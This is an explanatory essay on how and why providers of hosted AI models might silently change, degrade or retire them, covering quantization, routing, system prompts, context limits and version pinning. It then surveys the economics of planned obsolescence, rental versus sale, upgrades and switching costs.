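# Incentives for AI providers to silently change, degrade or retire deployed models

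## How a deployed model can change, and who can tell

Large language models are programs that generate text one fragment at a time, and most people use them over the internet. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run the models on their own machines and sell access through a chat application or an API, an interface to which a customer's own software sends requests. Any company that does this is a provider, whether or not it trained the model. A provider can alter, weaken or withdraw a model between one request and the next, even if a customer has built a product on it, because the customer, unlike someone who buys a spreadsheet program, has no copy to keep using.

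How much a provider can gain from silently changing a deployed model depends on what it can alter. A deployed model consists of its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and its serving configuration, which is everything else that shapes an answer. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking hosted models from outside, divides the product being sold into five items: the model family, the version, the numerical precision, the settings for generating text, and the conventions of the interface. A customer normally sees only a name and an answer, and has to take the five items on trust.

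### One request, there and back

Take a clerk at a small law firm who pastes a long lease into a chat application and asks which party pays for repairs.

The application begins the text it sends to the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about tone, length and conduct. Editing these instructions costs the provider almost nothing, and an instruction to be brief saves computation on every answer. Users rarely see the instructions, only the shorter or chattier answers that result. Edits can also affect more than style. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company withdrew a word limit from Claude Code, its programming tool, after tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

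The earlier conversation follows the system prompt in the model's input. The model keeps no memory between turns, so the application resends the old messages each time, and the provider's processors must hold intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word). Processor memory for these results is scarce. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that on four top-end processors, the weights of the full-precision version of its large model leave room for only 213,000 tokens of conversation. A provider can save memory by capping the conversation's length or discarding older material. Android Authority reported that OpenAI lowered one such cap from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 in July 2026 to reduce usage. If the clerk's provider did the same, she might find that the answers no longer took account of the first pages of the lease.

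Safeguards then inspect the request. Many are classifiers, which automatically flag risky content. They add a running cost, though Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic recently cut that cost substantially. The provider decides how much the user sees. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a switch that the user is told about. When a classifier flags certain biology questions to Claude Opus 5.5, the application reruns the question on the less capable Opus 5, shows a notice, labels the answer with the model that wrote it and charges that model's rates. Through the API, the same request stops unless the customer has set up a fallback.

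A router may also choose the model. The router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025 weighed the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and cues such as a request to think hard. Smaller "mini" models took over once a user reached a usage limit. List prices give a rough idea of what routing can save. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Luna at a twentieth of those prices. Routing under published rules is part of the product, whereas substitution means that the provider answers with a different model from the one it names and bills for. Substitution can also happen at gateways, which are companies that resell many providers' models through one address. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes gateways that substitute another model for all of a customer's traffic from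 those that do so for only a fraction, which it calls dilution. It lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible causes. Dilution is harder to notice because most answers still come from the right model.

A provider can replace a model's weights outright, by training the model further or substituting a successor. The provider spends money up front and can recoup it later through a better or cheaper product. Users may learn of the change from release notes, but these seldom explain how it was made. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced that GPT-5.5 Instant would give fewer overlong and bullet-heavy answers under the same name. They did not specify whether OpenAI had changed the weights or another part of the system.

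A subtler alteration keeps the trained model and stores its weights less precisely. This is quantization. Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers, two bytes each, so a model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes and needs at least two 80-gigabyte processors. At 4 bits it fills 35 gigabytes and fits on one, as *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) calculates for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Beam's 8-bit version shows how the rounding works. The largest number the 8-bit format can hold is 448. For each row of weights, the conversion program finds the largest absolute value and divides it by 448 to get a scale s. It then divides every weight v in the row by s and rounds to the nearest value the format allows:

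s = max|v| / 448,  q = round(v / s),  so that v ≈ s × q.

Suppose the largest weight in a row is 0.896, which makes s equal to 0.002. Dividing a weight of 0.3 by s gives 150. The nearest values the format can represent are 144 and 160, so the program stores 144, and the model then computes with 0.288 instead of 0.3. Billions of these small errors partly cancel out.

The saving depends on how busy the machine is. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects public timings for mid-sized open models. With a single user, the processor must read every weight from memory to produce each token, so smaller weights give faster answers. A 14-billion-weight model ran 2.12 times faster at 4 bits. With 256 requests running together, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and a 12-billion-weight model gained only 2% from 4-bit weights because it still did the arithmetic in 16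 bits. Beam's 4-bit version does the arithmetic for most of its weights in 4 bits too. At the same speed per user, its developers measured 6.0 times the output per processor of the 16-bit version, and 1.6 times for the 8-bit one.

Running a model at lower numerical precision barely reduces its scores on standard tests, and an ordinary user would see a faster answer or no difference. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Beam kept 99.93% and 98.98% of the original's median benchmark scores and refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. But the 4-bit version scored lower on 16 of 22 benchmarks, and its average across all 22 fell by 0.45 points. Its most likely next token also differed from the original's at about one position in thirty, which is enough to change the course of a long answer. Averages can hide a larger loss on one kind of task. In the tables that Kadvani and colleagues assembled,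 4-bit versions mostly lost about one point on a general-knowledge test but up to four on school mathematics.

Many models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. Reasoning effort is how much computation a model may spend on this, and lowering it saves tokens on every difficult question. Users get faster replies, but somewhat worse ones on hard problems. OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026, saying that users preferred faster responses.

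Some ways of cutting costs do not change a model's answers. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, rejecting those that fail a statistical test. This preserves the large model's output probabilities exactly, and it made Beam between 1.9 and 3.0 times faster. A provider can therefore cut costs honestly, and evidence of cost-cutting is not by itself evidence of worse answers.

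The provider writes the label that comes back with an answer. OpenAI has offered a field called the system fingerprint to represent the configuration that produced the answer. In the forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer reported getting two different fingerprints from four requests to the same older model, so a new fingerprint does not necessarily mean the model was updated. Outside testers could learn more from log probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model, but OpenAI does not supply them for GPT-6 Astra.

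### Sorting the changes

A change is any alteration to the weights or the serving configuration. A degradation is a change that makes answers worse for some use, even if it improves them for another. Shorter answers, for example, may suit a commuter but ruin a legal memo, so a provider can sincerely announce an improvement that some customers experience as a loss. Retirement ends access to a model. OpenAI calls a model deprecated once it has announced that the model will be retired, and shut down once the model stops accepting requests. After a shutdown, the provider may return an error or redirect users to another model. OpenAI redirected users in ChatGPT, where conversations begun with GPT-5.1 continued on newer models after March 2026.

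For all of these, it also matters whether the provider told users and whether it intended the effect. A change is silent if the provider does not tell the affected users when it takes effect, even if it gave a general warning elsewhere. For example, Anthropic disclosed one set of hidden interventions in what Fortune (2026) described as a 319-page safety document, but users whose requests triggered one would not have known. An effect counts as intended if the provider foresaw it and went ahead, even reluctantly. The examples below are invented.

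| | Provider intended the effect | Provider did not intend the effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider told users** | A provider emails its free users that a smaller model will answer them from Monday. | A provider announces a system prompt for shorter answers. The prompt also makes the model leave warnings out of advice on medicines, which nobody had tested. |
| **Provider did not tell users** | A provider moves its evening traffic to 4-bit weights, knowing that long calculations will fail slightly more often. | An engineer updates a software library, and dates in Turkish documents start to come out a day early. |

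Users can answer the first question by reading their email and the release notes. The second is much harder to answer because the two cases in the bottom row look alike from outside. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can show that a service differs from a trusted reference copy, but not which component changed or whether the change was intentional.

### Names and prices

Customers can protect themselves from some changes through the model name they request. A snapshot is a named version, usually with a date, that the provider promises to keep fixed. An alias is a name that the provider may point to a newer snapshot at any time. Version pinning means requesting one snapshot by name, so that later releases do not alter the results. The name doesn't always show which type it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, while "claude-sonnet-4-6"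 is a snapshot. OpenAI moved its alias "chat-latest" to new models in August, October and November 2026. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes what a "latest" name points to, but says only that its stable models "usually don't change". Even when a customer pins a snapshot, other parts of the system can change. Anthropic fixes the weights behind each snapshot but reserves the right to change the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and warns that behaviour may shift slightly as a result.

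How a provider can save money also depends on how it sells access. API customers usually choose a model and pay for each token in and out. Long answers bring in revenue under this arrangement, so the provider gains by making each token cheaper to produce. Consumer subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so every extra token adds to the provider's costs. This gives the provider reason to shorten the model's thinking, trim the conversation history and send requests to smaller models. Subscriptions are also less specific about which model the customer gets. OpenAI tells business customers that the model behind its "Instant" option can change as newer ones arrive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro are automatically moved to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes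 exact limits for free accounts, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), so those users cannot tell when to expect a weaker model.

### Four possible motives

Users most readily suspect that providers change models to save computation. If that is the main motive, changes should be towards lower precision, smaller models, less thinking and shorter histories, and they should be most common where customers pay a flat fee or cannot see the difference. Changes in this direction would not by themselves prove the motive, because users also like fast answers, and cutting thinking time both saves computation and speeds up answers.

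A provider may instead want to move users to newer products, typically by retiring older ones. Retiring an old model that is popular and cheap to run would point to this motive. The two motives overlap in practice. OpenAI said it retired o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in 2026 because their usage was limited and because it wanted to "better serve our newer, most capable models". The second reason is partly about scarce processors.

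Attempts to limit harm or competition should leave a different trace, with changes confined to a few subjects or customers. This motive gives a provider its best argument for secrecy, because an attacker could use a notice to work out which requests to rephrase. A provider can also cite harm prevention to justify a change that serves its commercial interests. The hidden interventions in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic abandoned within days of announcing them, targeted requests to build advanced AI models. In a passage quoted in *10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic cited both the danger of speeding up AI development and its own ban on using Claude to build competing models.

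The remaining possibility is that a model changes by mistake. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault that had impaired how two GPT-6 models handled images, and nothing suggests that it gained from the fault. Errors should not consistently help or hurt the provider, and some should cost it money. But incentives can still play a part, because testing every change on every kind of use is expensive, and a provider has less reason to pay for it if customers cannot detect small faults.

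## Theory: planned obsolescence when a product is sold and when it is rented

The suspicion that companies weaken their products so that customers must buy again is much older than AI. Economists call this practice planned obsolescence, and their usual examples are light bulbs, cars and textbooks. A buyer who knows that a bulb will fail after one year pays less for it than for one that lasts ten, so the maker seems to gain nothing from the early failure. The best-known explanation of why the maker might still profit applies only if it sells the product. It does not apply if the maker rents the product out, as companies do with most leading AI models.

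### A monopolist competing with itself

A durable good is one that a buyer purchases once and uses over several periods. In *Durability and Monopoly*, the economist Ronald Coase (1972) argued that a monopolist (a seller without rivals) who owned the entire stock of a completely durable good would have to charge the competitive price, which just covers the cost of supplying one more unit. The monopolist could not hold some of the stock back and charge a high price for the rest, as one would expect.

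The Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023) explains the reasoning. Once the keenest customers have bought at a high price, the seller can earn more by cutting the price for everyone else, because he owes the early buyers no refund. Customers foresee the cut and wait for it. If the seller can change his price quickly, they lose almost nothing by waiting, so he has to start at the low price. Economists call this result the Coase conjecture.

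A monopolist who sells a durable good can't convince buyers that he will stop selling. Coase's remedies for this are to rent the good out, commit to a production schedule, promise buyers refunds if the price falls, or make the good less durable. Orbach explains the last remedy in *The Durapolist Puzzle* (2004) with the example of a monopolist who can make one-year or ten-year bulbs at the same cost. After he sells ten-year bulbs to the keenest customers, his only prospects for years are people still using candles, so he cuts the price to reach them. With one-year bulbs, the keenest customers return before he has lowered the price for the others, and a cut would lose him money on their repeat purchases. He may therefore prefer the worse bulb even though the better one costs no more to make.

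### The two-period case

Bulow (1982), in *Durable-Goods Monopolists*, reduced the problem to two periods, and the lecture notes *Durable Good Monopoly* work through his example. Suppose the product costs nothing to make and money is worth the same in both periods. Customers differ in how much they value the product. When Q units are in use, the price of one period's use is 1 − Q.

A monopolist who rents earns Q(1 − Q) each period. This is highest when Q is 0.5, where the price is 0.5 and revenue is 0.25, so he earns 0.50 over two periods.

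For a monopolist who sells a good that lasts both periods, the calculation runs backwards. Suppose he has already sold q₁ units. If he sells q₂ more in the second period, the price will be 1 − q₁ − q₂, and his second-period revenue is highest when

q₂ = (1 − q₁)/2,

which makes the second-period price (1 − q₁)/2 as well. First-period customers foresee this. They pay for one period's use, worth 1 − q₁ to the least keen buyer among them, plus whatever the good will fetch in the second period:

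p₁ = (1 − q₁) + (1 − q₁)/2 = 1.5(1 − q₁).

The seller's total revenue is therefore 1.5q₁(1 − q₁) + (1 − q₁)²/4, which peaks at q₁ = 0.4.

| Arrangement | First period | Second period | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.5 units at 0.50 | 0.5 units at 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sell a good that lasts both periods | 0.4 units at 0.90 | 0.3 more units at 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Sell a lasting good, with a binding promise to stop | 0.5 units at 1.00 | none | 0.50 |
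| Sell a one-period good twice | 0.5 units at 0.50 | 0.5 units at 0.50 | 0.50 |

The promise has to be binding because the seller would be tempted to break it. After serving half the market, he could sell another 0.25 units at 0.25 each and earn an extra 0.0625. But customers who expected this would have paid 0.75 each for the first units instead of 1.00, and he would earn only 0.4375 in total.

Making the good wear out raises the seller's profit, as the promise does. If a share δ of the first-period units survives into the second period, the most the seller can earn over both periods is 1/4 + 1/(4 + δ²). That is 0.45 when every unit survives, about 0.485 when half do and 0.50 when none do. A firm that rents out the good already earns 0.50 when the good lasts. Customers lose from wear. Their combined benefit, net of what they pay, is 0.325 when the seller sells a lasting good without the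 promise, and 0.25 when it makes the promise, rents out the good or sells one that wears out completely after the first period.

In this example replacements are free, so wear wastes nothing. *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (Bulow 1986) gives another example, in which wear is costly. The price of one period's use is 100 − Q, where Q is the number of units in use. A first-period unit costs 20 to make, however long it lasts, and a second-period unit costs 10. A renter makes 45 units, builds them to last and rents them out in both periods, for a profit of 4,050. A seller makes 40 units, designs them so that only half survive into the second period, and then makes 35 more, for a profit of 3,725. If the seller had made all its units last, which would have cost nothing extra, its best profit would have been 3,645.

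### Swan's objection and Bulow's answer

Peter Swan argued in 1970 that monopoly does not affect durability. Waldman (2004) explains in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets* that Swan assumed customers want "service units", such as hours of light, and do not care how many bulbs supply them. A monopolist restricts the amount of light to raise its price. But the monopolist still makes the most money by producing that amount as cheaply as possible, which determines how long the bulbs should last. In many cases, a competitive industry would choose the same durability.

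Swan's result holds only if ageing does nothing but reduce the number of service units in a product, so that enough old units can replace a new one, and if the market has settled into a steady state. The basic version also assumes that customers and firms discount the future at the same rate, that costs rise in proportion to output and that customers make no decisions about maintenance. Economists spent much of the 1970s relaxing these assumptions, and the result held under some of the changes but not others. Waldman finds the interchangeability of old and new units the least realistic assumption, since no number of old refrigerators can replace a new one. The assumption is no more realistic for AI models, because ten copies of an old model may all fail on a problem that its successor solves.

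Bulow found a different fault. Swan's monopolist chooses durability as though he could fix his second-period output in advance. On that assumption, he spends on durability until making one more unit survive costs as much as replacing it later:

(1/q₁) · ∂C₁/∂δ = C₂′.

Here C₁ is the total cost of the first-period units and C₂′ is the cost of one more unit in the second period. A seller who cannot bind himself faces an extra term:

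(1/q₁) · ∂C₁/∂δ = C₂′ + δq₁ · f₂′ · d(δq₁ + q₂)/d(δq₁).

The factor δq₁ is the number of old units that survive. The factor f₂′, which is negative, is the change in the price of second-period use when one more unit comes onto the market. The last factor is the rise in the total stock when one more old unit survives, which is one half in the two-period case above. Multiplied together, the three factors give the value that extra durability destroys for people who have already bought. The seller ignores their loss in the second period, but buyers anticipate it and pay him less in the first, so he makes the product less durable than is efficient. If marginal cost falls with output more steeply than the demand curve does, a monopolist would instead make the product too durable. A monopolist who rents out the product owns all the old units and bears any loss in their value himself, so the extra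 term vanishes and Swan's conclusion holds.

Economists disagree about how often sellers face Coase's problem. Waldman thinks it is rare, because companies can usually commit to future prices by contract or earn a reputation for holding them. He expects the same problem to be more common in decisions about research and new products, which are harder to write into a contract. Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski (1989), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand*, found that neither Coase's conjecture nor the claim that sellers do better by renting holds when there are finitely many buyers who act strategically.

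Suppose a product lasts two periods and has only two potential customers, who value each period's use at 5 and 2. A firm that rents it out earns most by charging 5 each period and serving only the keener customer, for a total of 10. A firm that sells it can ask 10 at the start. The keener customer buys at once because she knows that the seller would have no reason to cut the price below 5 until she had bought. The seller then sells to the other customer for 2, for a total of 12. Coase's logic therefore applies better to a provider with millions of subscribers than to one that negotiates with a few very large clients.

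### Several sellers

Rivals give a seller a reason to make durable goods after all. In Bulow's model of an oligopoly, a market with a few sellers, each company chooses how much to produce. Goods that customers already own reduce the demand for new ones, including those of competitors, who respond by making less. If all levels of durability are equally cheap to supply, the share of units that each of n identical sellers wants to survive is

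(n² − 1)/(n² + 1).

This is 0 for a monopolist, 0.6 for two companies and 0.8 for three, and it approaches 1 as the number of companies grows. The companies would earn more if they all agreed to make goods that wear out sooner. The result also depends on how they compete. If they compete on price, a company's durable goods may lead its rivals to charge less, and the company would then want to make its goods less durable.

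Selling a larger share of machines instead of renting them out has the same effect as making them more durable, because it leaves customers with more working machines. Bucovetsky and Chilton (1986), in *Concurrent Renting and Selling in a Durable-Goods Monopoly under Threat of Entry*, likewise found that a monopolist who would otherwise rent out all its output sells part of it when it expects a competitor.

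Bulow checked the prediction against the computer maker IBM and the copier maker Xerox, which had both dominated their markets and then faced more competition. Between 1970 and 1983, the share of revenue from sales rose from 27.0% to 57.9% at IBM and from 21.8% to 45.9% at Xerox. He listed at least five reasons for caution, including changes in tax law that made leasing less attractive. The evidence is weak because it covers only two companies and several things changed at once.

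### Access to a model is a rental

A customer who pays by the token or by the month is renting the model. The provider keeps the weights and bears the loss if a better model makes them less valuable. Customers have no reason to wait for a lower price, since they can subscribe now and pay less when the price falls. Leasing solves Coase's problem only if the leases are short. Waldman uses this point to explain why the problem probably did not motivate the United Shoe Machinery company, which leased its machines for seventeen years. Payment by the token is about as short as a lease can be. An annual plan paid in advance is partly a sale, because the provider has already been paid for the rest of the year.

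The classical motive for planned obsolescence therefore largely disappears for hosted models. A provider that rents out access to its model is in the position of Bulow's renter, who built his 45 units to last. The weights are also expensive to replace. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts the cost of a leading training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the older model still answers as well as it did when it was released.

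A company that rents out its products can still have another motive for retiring old ones. Waldman argued in 1997 that a company with market power may rent out its products and scrap the old ones when they come back, because a cheap old product limits what it can charge for a new one. For example, a provider might have two models that cost nothing to run. A bank values the new model at $100 a month and the old one at $70, while a student values them at $22 and $20. If the provider offers the old model for $20 so that the student will buy it, the bank could buy it too and come out $50 ahead, so the bank will pay at most $50 for the new model. Total revenue is then $70 a month. If the provider withdraws the old model, it can charge the bank $100 for the new one, which raises revenue to $100 but leaves the student without a model.

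Retiring the old model is profitable here only because there are few students and no rivals. With three students, keeping both models brings in $110, while withdrawing the old one still brings in $100. If a competitor sells something as good as the old model for $20, the bank will pay at most $50 for the new model whatever the provider does, so retiring the old one only loses the student's $20.

### Downloadable weights are closer to a sale

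Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats the choice between publishing weights and offering only API access as one dimension of openness, which affects how much it costs a business to adapt a model. That choice also determines who can change the model later. Once a law firm has the weights on its own machines, the developer cannot shorten the model's reasoning, send questions to a smaller model or retire the model. The weights do not wear out, so every old release can keep competing with newer ones for as long as somebody has a copy. The developer can still make an old release obsolete by publishing a better one. Waldman (1996), in *Planned Obsolescence and the R&D Decision*, found that a monopolist that sells its product, unlike one that rents it out, has an incentive to overdo such improvements at the expense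 of its own profits.

The comparison with Coase's seller is imperfect. Many developers give their weights away, so customers have no price cut to wait for. Where the licence allows it, anyone who downloads a model can copy it and supply it to others, which the owner of a shoe machine could not do with the machine. AI chips fit the theory more closely because manufacturers sell them. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies Coase's argument to chips and estimates that each generation offers about five times the throughput of the one before, which lowers the value of the millions of chips already in use.

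An open model gives the protection of a sale only to customers who run it themselves. If the law firm's clerk uses one through a hosting company, she is renting again, and the host can change the model as any other provider can.

### What the customer builds

One could object to this analysis that the relevant durable good is the work a customer puts into using the model. The customer rents the model but owns this work, which includes prompts refined over months, training examples for fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own material) and tests showing that the system is safe to use. Much of it suits only one model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* gives a small example: providers have their own formats for letting a model call outside software, so a customer who switches providers has to write adapters. A fine-tuned model that exists only on the provider's machines may become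 useless when the provider retires the model it was built on.

The objection is right that a provider can destroy value that belongs to its customers when it changes a model, without having to compensate them. Customers who expect this will invest less in any one model, much as buyers in Coase's model hold back.

But the provider's motive is different. Bulow's seller gains from wear because it removes units that would otherwise push down the price of new ones, whereas a customer's prompts raise the price a provider can charge for access to the model they were written for. Suppose a model is worth $100 a month to the law firm with its tested prompts and $80 without them, and a rival offers a model worth $80 for $50. The firm would gain $30 a month from the rival's model, so its present provider can charge up to $70 while the prompts work, but only $50 if an update breaks them.

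Bulow mentions a similar case in a footnote, a good that makes its buyers want more of it later, and credits the idea to Barry Nalebuff. The example is heroin, where a monopolist would want the habit to last and each dose to wear off. By that logic, a provider should want customers to accumulate prompts and tests, and should make model changes that break them only if it saves or earns more from those changes than it loses.

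Renting does not remove every conflict over this investment. Waldman and Dennis Carlton studied a monopolist whose customers also need a second, complementary product. Renting let the monopolist collect the profit from later upgrades to the second product, but not necessarily the profit from customers' switching costs, so it might still shut out a better competitor. Such lock-in gives a provider its own reasons for choosing when to upgrade or retire a product, even if nothing wears out.

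### Which assumptions fail for AI

Coase's seller has no competitors, whereas AI providers lose business to one another within weeks. Zhang and colleagues tracked model versions from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where users can switch models by changing one line of text. The typical leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and the same company's newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on the demand model. Rivals make models obsolete without any planning by the provider, and a provider that withdraws an old model risks losing its users to them.

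These figures come from customers who switch models unusually readily. OpenRouter's data exclude the providers' own chat applications and large companies with negotiated contracts, and Zhang and colleagues expect businesses that have tested a model thoroughly to move more slowly. Leading versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks and of role-play in seven months, but they lost none of their share of translation. A version's income can also stay steady while its share falls. The whole market's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so the median leading version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before.

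Competition limits what AI providers can charge, but large price differences remain. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, an open model, performed roughly as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at about a twentieth of the price, which restrained closed providers even where customers did not switch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. Yet *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that even drastic price differences did not fully shift demand, and concluded that closed providers keep their pricing power for critical work. Bulow's oligopoly model therefore fits this market better than his monopoly model, although it assumes that competitors make identical goods.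 Planned obsolescence can also occur in competitive markets. Grout and Park (2005) studied this possibility because car makers bring out new models every year despite having rivals.

AI models also improve quickly, while Coase's and Bulow's monopolists keep selling the same product. Coase's customers wait for the seller to cut its price, but AI providers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Zhang and colleagues found that closed models' list prices changed in fewer than 5% of the months they observed. New models kept arriving, though, so the price of a given level of quality still fell by about 70% a year. Falling costs weaken Coase's conclusion even for a single seller. In *Durable goods monopoly* (2017), the seller serves the keenest buyers first and the others only once production has become cheap enough. The keenest buyers would have to wait a long time for the lower price, so the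 seller can charge them more. Bulow thought that leaving out new products might be his paper's greatest weakness. He suspected that planned obsolescence has more to do with how often a company replaces a product, and whether the replacement works with what customers already have, than with how long each unit lasts.

Bulow's model also assumes that renting out an existing unit for a second period costs nothing. An AI provider needs processors for every answer, and when they are all busy it can serve one customer only by making another wait. Kahn (1986), in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, showed that a monopolist whose costs rise with output expands more slowly than Coase supposed, so scarce computation would protect even a provider that sold its models outright. But scarcity also gives a provider that rents its models a motive to retire or degrade them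 that the classical theory lacks. Suppose a processor earns $3 an hour running an old model and could earn $5 running a new one. The provider gains $2 an hour by retiring the old model, even though it is profitable and works perfectly. The provider could also free processor time by keeping the old model but using less computation for each answer.

Whether that second course is profitable depends on what customers notice. In the two-period case, buyers know how long the good will last and reduce what they pay accordingly, so the seller bears the cost of his own temptation. Bulow deliberately excluded markets in which buyers cannot observe durability before they buy and the maker saves money by producing shoddy goods. Hosted models are much closer to those markets, because a customer cannot see whether the model processing her lease uses 16-bit or 4-bit weights.

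## Theory: upgrades, switching costs and the decision to retire a model

A ten-year-old word processor still works as well as it did when new, but many owners feel they have to replace it. Bulow suspected that planned obsolescence has more to do with new versions than with wear. This led economists to study products like word processors and ask when a seller profits from a new version that its existing customers would rather do without.

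### New versions that devalue old ones

Waldman (1993), in *A new perspective on planned obsolescence*, studied a monopolist whose product has a network effect, meaning that customers care which version other people use. Word processors are an example because their users exchange files. The monopolist can later sell a new version that is incompatible with the old one, and it cannot commit in advance not to do so. According to Ellison and Fudenberg in *The neo-Luddite's lament* (2000), releasing the new version lowers both the monopolist's profits and social welfare.

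In *Upgrades, Tradeins, and Buybacks*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1998) asked what a monopolist does about the old version of a product once the new one is ready. They compared textbooks, which anonymous owners can resell, with software, which has no second-hand market but whose owners can prove they bought the earlier version. A textbook monopolist may keep producing the old version or buy copies back. A software monopolist offers owners a discount on the upgrade only under some conditions.

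If an architect values the old version of a drawing program at $60 and the new one at $100, and already has the old one, she will pay at most $40 to upgrade. If newcomers will pay $70, the seller should offer her a discount. If they will pay only $30, the seller would like to charge her more than them, but she can hide her earlier purchase and buy as a newcomer. A company that hosts an AI model can remove the old version from the market more easily, because it can switch the model off without having to buy back copies.

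Ellison and Fudenberg wanted to explain complaints about "forced upgrades" in the 1990s. New versions of programs such as Microsoft Word could open old files, but old versions could not open new ones. In their first model, a monopolist sells software to identical customers over two periods, and more customers arrive in the second. Copies cost nothing to make, nobody rents software, and existing users must spend effort learning a new version. Users of the new version can exchange files with everyone, while users of the old version can exchange them only with one another.

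Suppose 80 people buy the first version and 20 newcomers arrive later. The new version is worth $5 more to everyone, but an existing user needs $10 worth of effort to learn it. Compatibility is worth 30 cents for each person on the network, so an existing user who keeps the old version loses $6 when the newcomers buy the new one.

The new version adds $500 of value across 100 people and costs the existing users $800 in effort, so all of them together would be $300 better off without it. More generally, when compatibility matters more than the cost of learning, everyone's upgrading is worthwhile only if

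g > s × k,

where g is the gain in quality, s is the share of customers who already own the old version and k is the cost of learning the new one. Here g is $5 and s × k is $8.

The monopolist will release the new version anyway. In the second period, newcomers pay $5 more for it than they would for the old one, which brings in $100. An existing user who upgrades gets $5 of extra quality and keeps $6 of compatibility but puts in $10 of effort, so she will pay $1 for the upgrade, which brings in another $80 across all existing users.

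But the first buyers foresee the upgrade. Each expects it to leave them $6 worse off than if the old version had remained the only one, so each pays $6 less at the start. The monopolist therefore gives up $480 in the first period to gain $180 in the second. It bears the whole $300 loss and would have been better off with a binding promise not to release the upgrade. Charging more later would not help. A user who expected everyone else to upgrade would pay up to $25 to avoid being left alone on the old version, but buyers who foresaw that fee would deduct it from the first price.

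The monopolist in Waldman's analysis could solve the problem by promising free upgrades. That promise would not solve it in Ellison and Fudenberg's analysis, where the main obstacle is the effort users must put into upgrading. Similarly, a business that must retest its whole system on a new AI model has to do that work even if the provider charges nothing extra for the model.

Ellison and Fudenberg's second model leaves out the commitment problem and lets customers differ. The price of the old version depends on its least keen buyer, who in this model also cares least about compatibility. Each upgrade sold harms the old version's other users more than it harms that buyer, and the monopolist ignores this extra harm. Suppose the keenest customer would pay a for compatibility with the whole market. In one limiting case, where very few people upgrade, each upgrade adds a/4 of value, net of its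 cost, but the users who keep the old version lose 3a/8. Banning the upgrade would raise total welfare in that case.

Neither result holds without network effects, because existing users could then ignore an upgrade they did not want. Most businesses that use hosted models do not need to be on the same version as other users. But retiring a model puts them in a similar position, because they can no longer keep using the old version.

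Other economists doubt that sellers produce too many new versions. Ruiz (2002) pointed out in *Another Perspective on Planned Obsolescence* that if the benefits of compatibility arrive even slightly late, users have a reason to let others adopt the new version first. Fishman, Gandal and Shy (1993) argued in *Planned Obsolescence as an Engine of Technological Progress* that a competitive market may make products last too long, and that technical progress may depend on planned obsolescence.

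### Switching costs and hold-up

Ellison and Fudenberg excluded renting from their first model partly because a monopolist that rents out software can exploit customers who have already invested in getting started. Economists call this problem hold-up, and customers of a hosted AI model are exposed to it.

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this field, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) define a switching cost as an investment in one seller that a customer would have to repeat with another. Economists have seldom measured these costs directly. One study in the survey estimated them at about 4% of the loan for Norwegian bank customers. Another, which controlled for other influences on the match between agency and vendor, found that American federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s favoured the vendor they already used.

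The survey's basic model has two identical companies and one customer, who needs a service in each of two periods. Supplying it costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing supplier between them costs the customer s. In the second period, her supplier can charge her up to s more than its rival's cost:

p₂ = c₂ + s.

Both companies want that extra profit, so they compete for her in the first period until the price falls to

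p₁ = c₁ − s.

If the service costs $10 to provide each time and switching costs $4, a customer pays $6 and then $14. The total is $20, the same as without switching costs. Locked-in customers who pay high prices have therefore not necessarily lost out overall.

Farrell and Klemperer think real markets usually work less well than this. A very low opening price may attract people who leave when it ends, and companies may spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts. Companies can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as easily as through high prices, so fixing the price in a contract does not solve the problem if the contract cannot also fix the quality.

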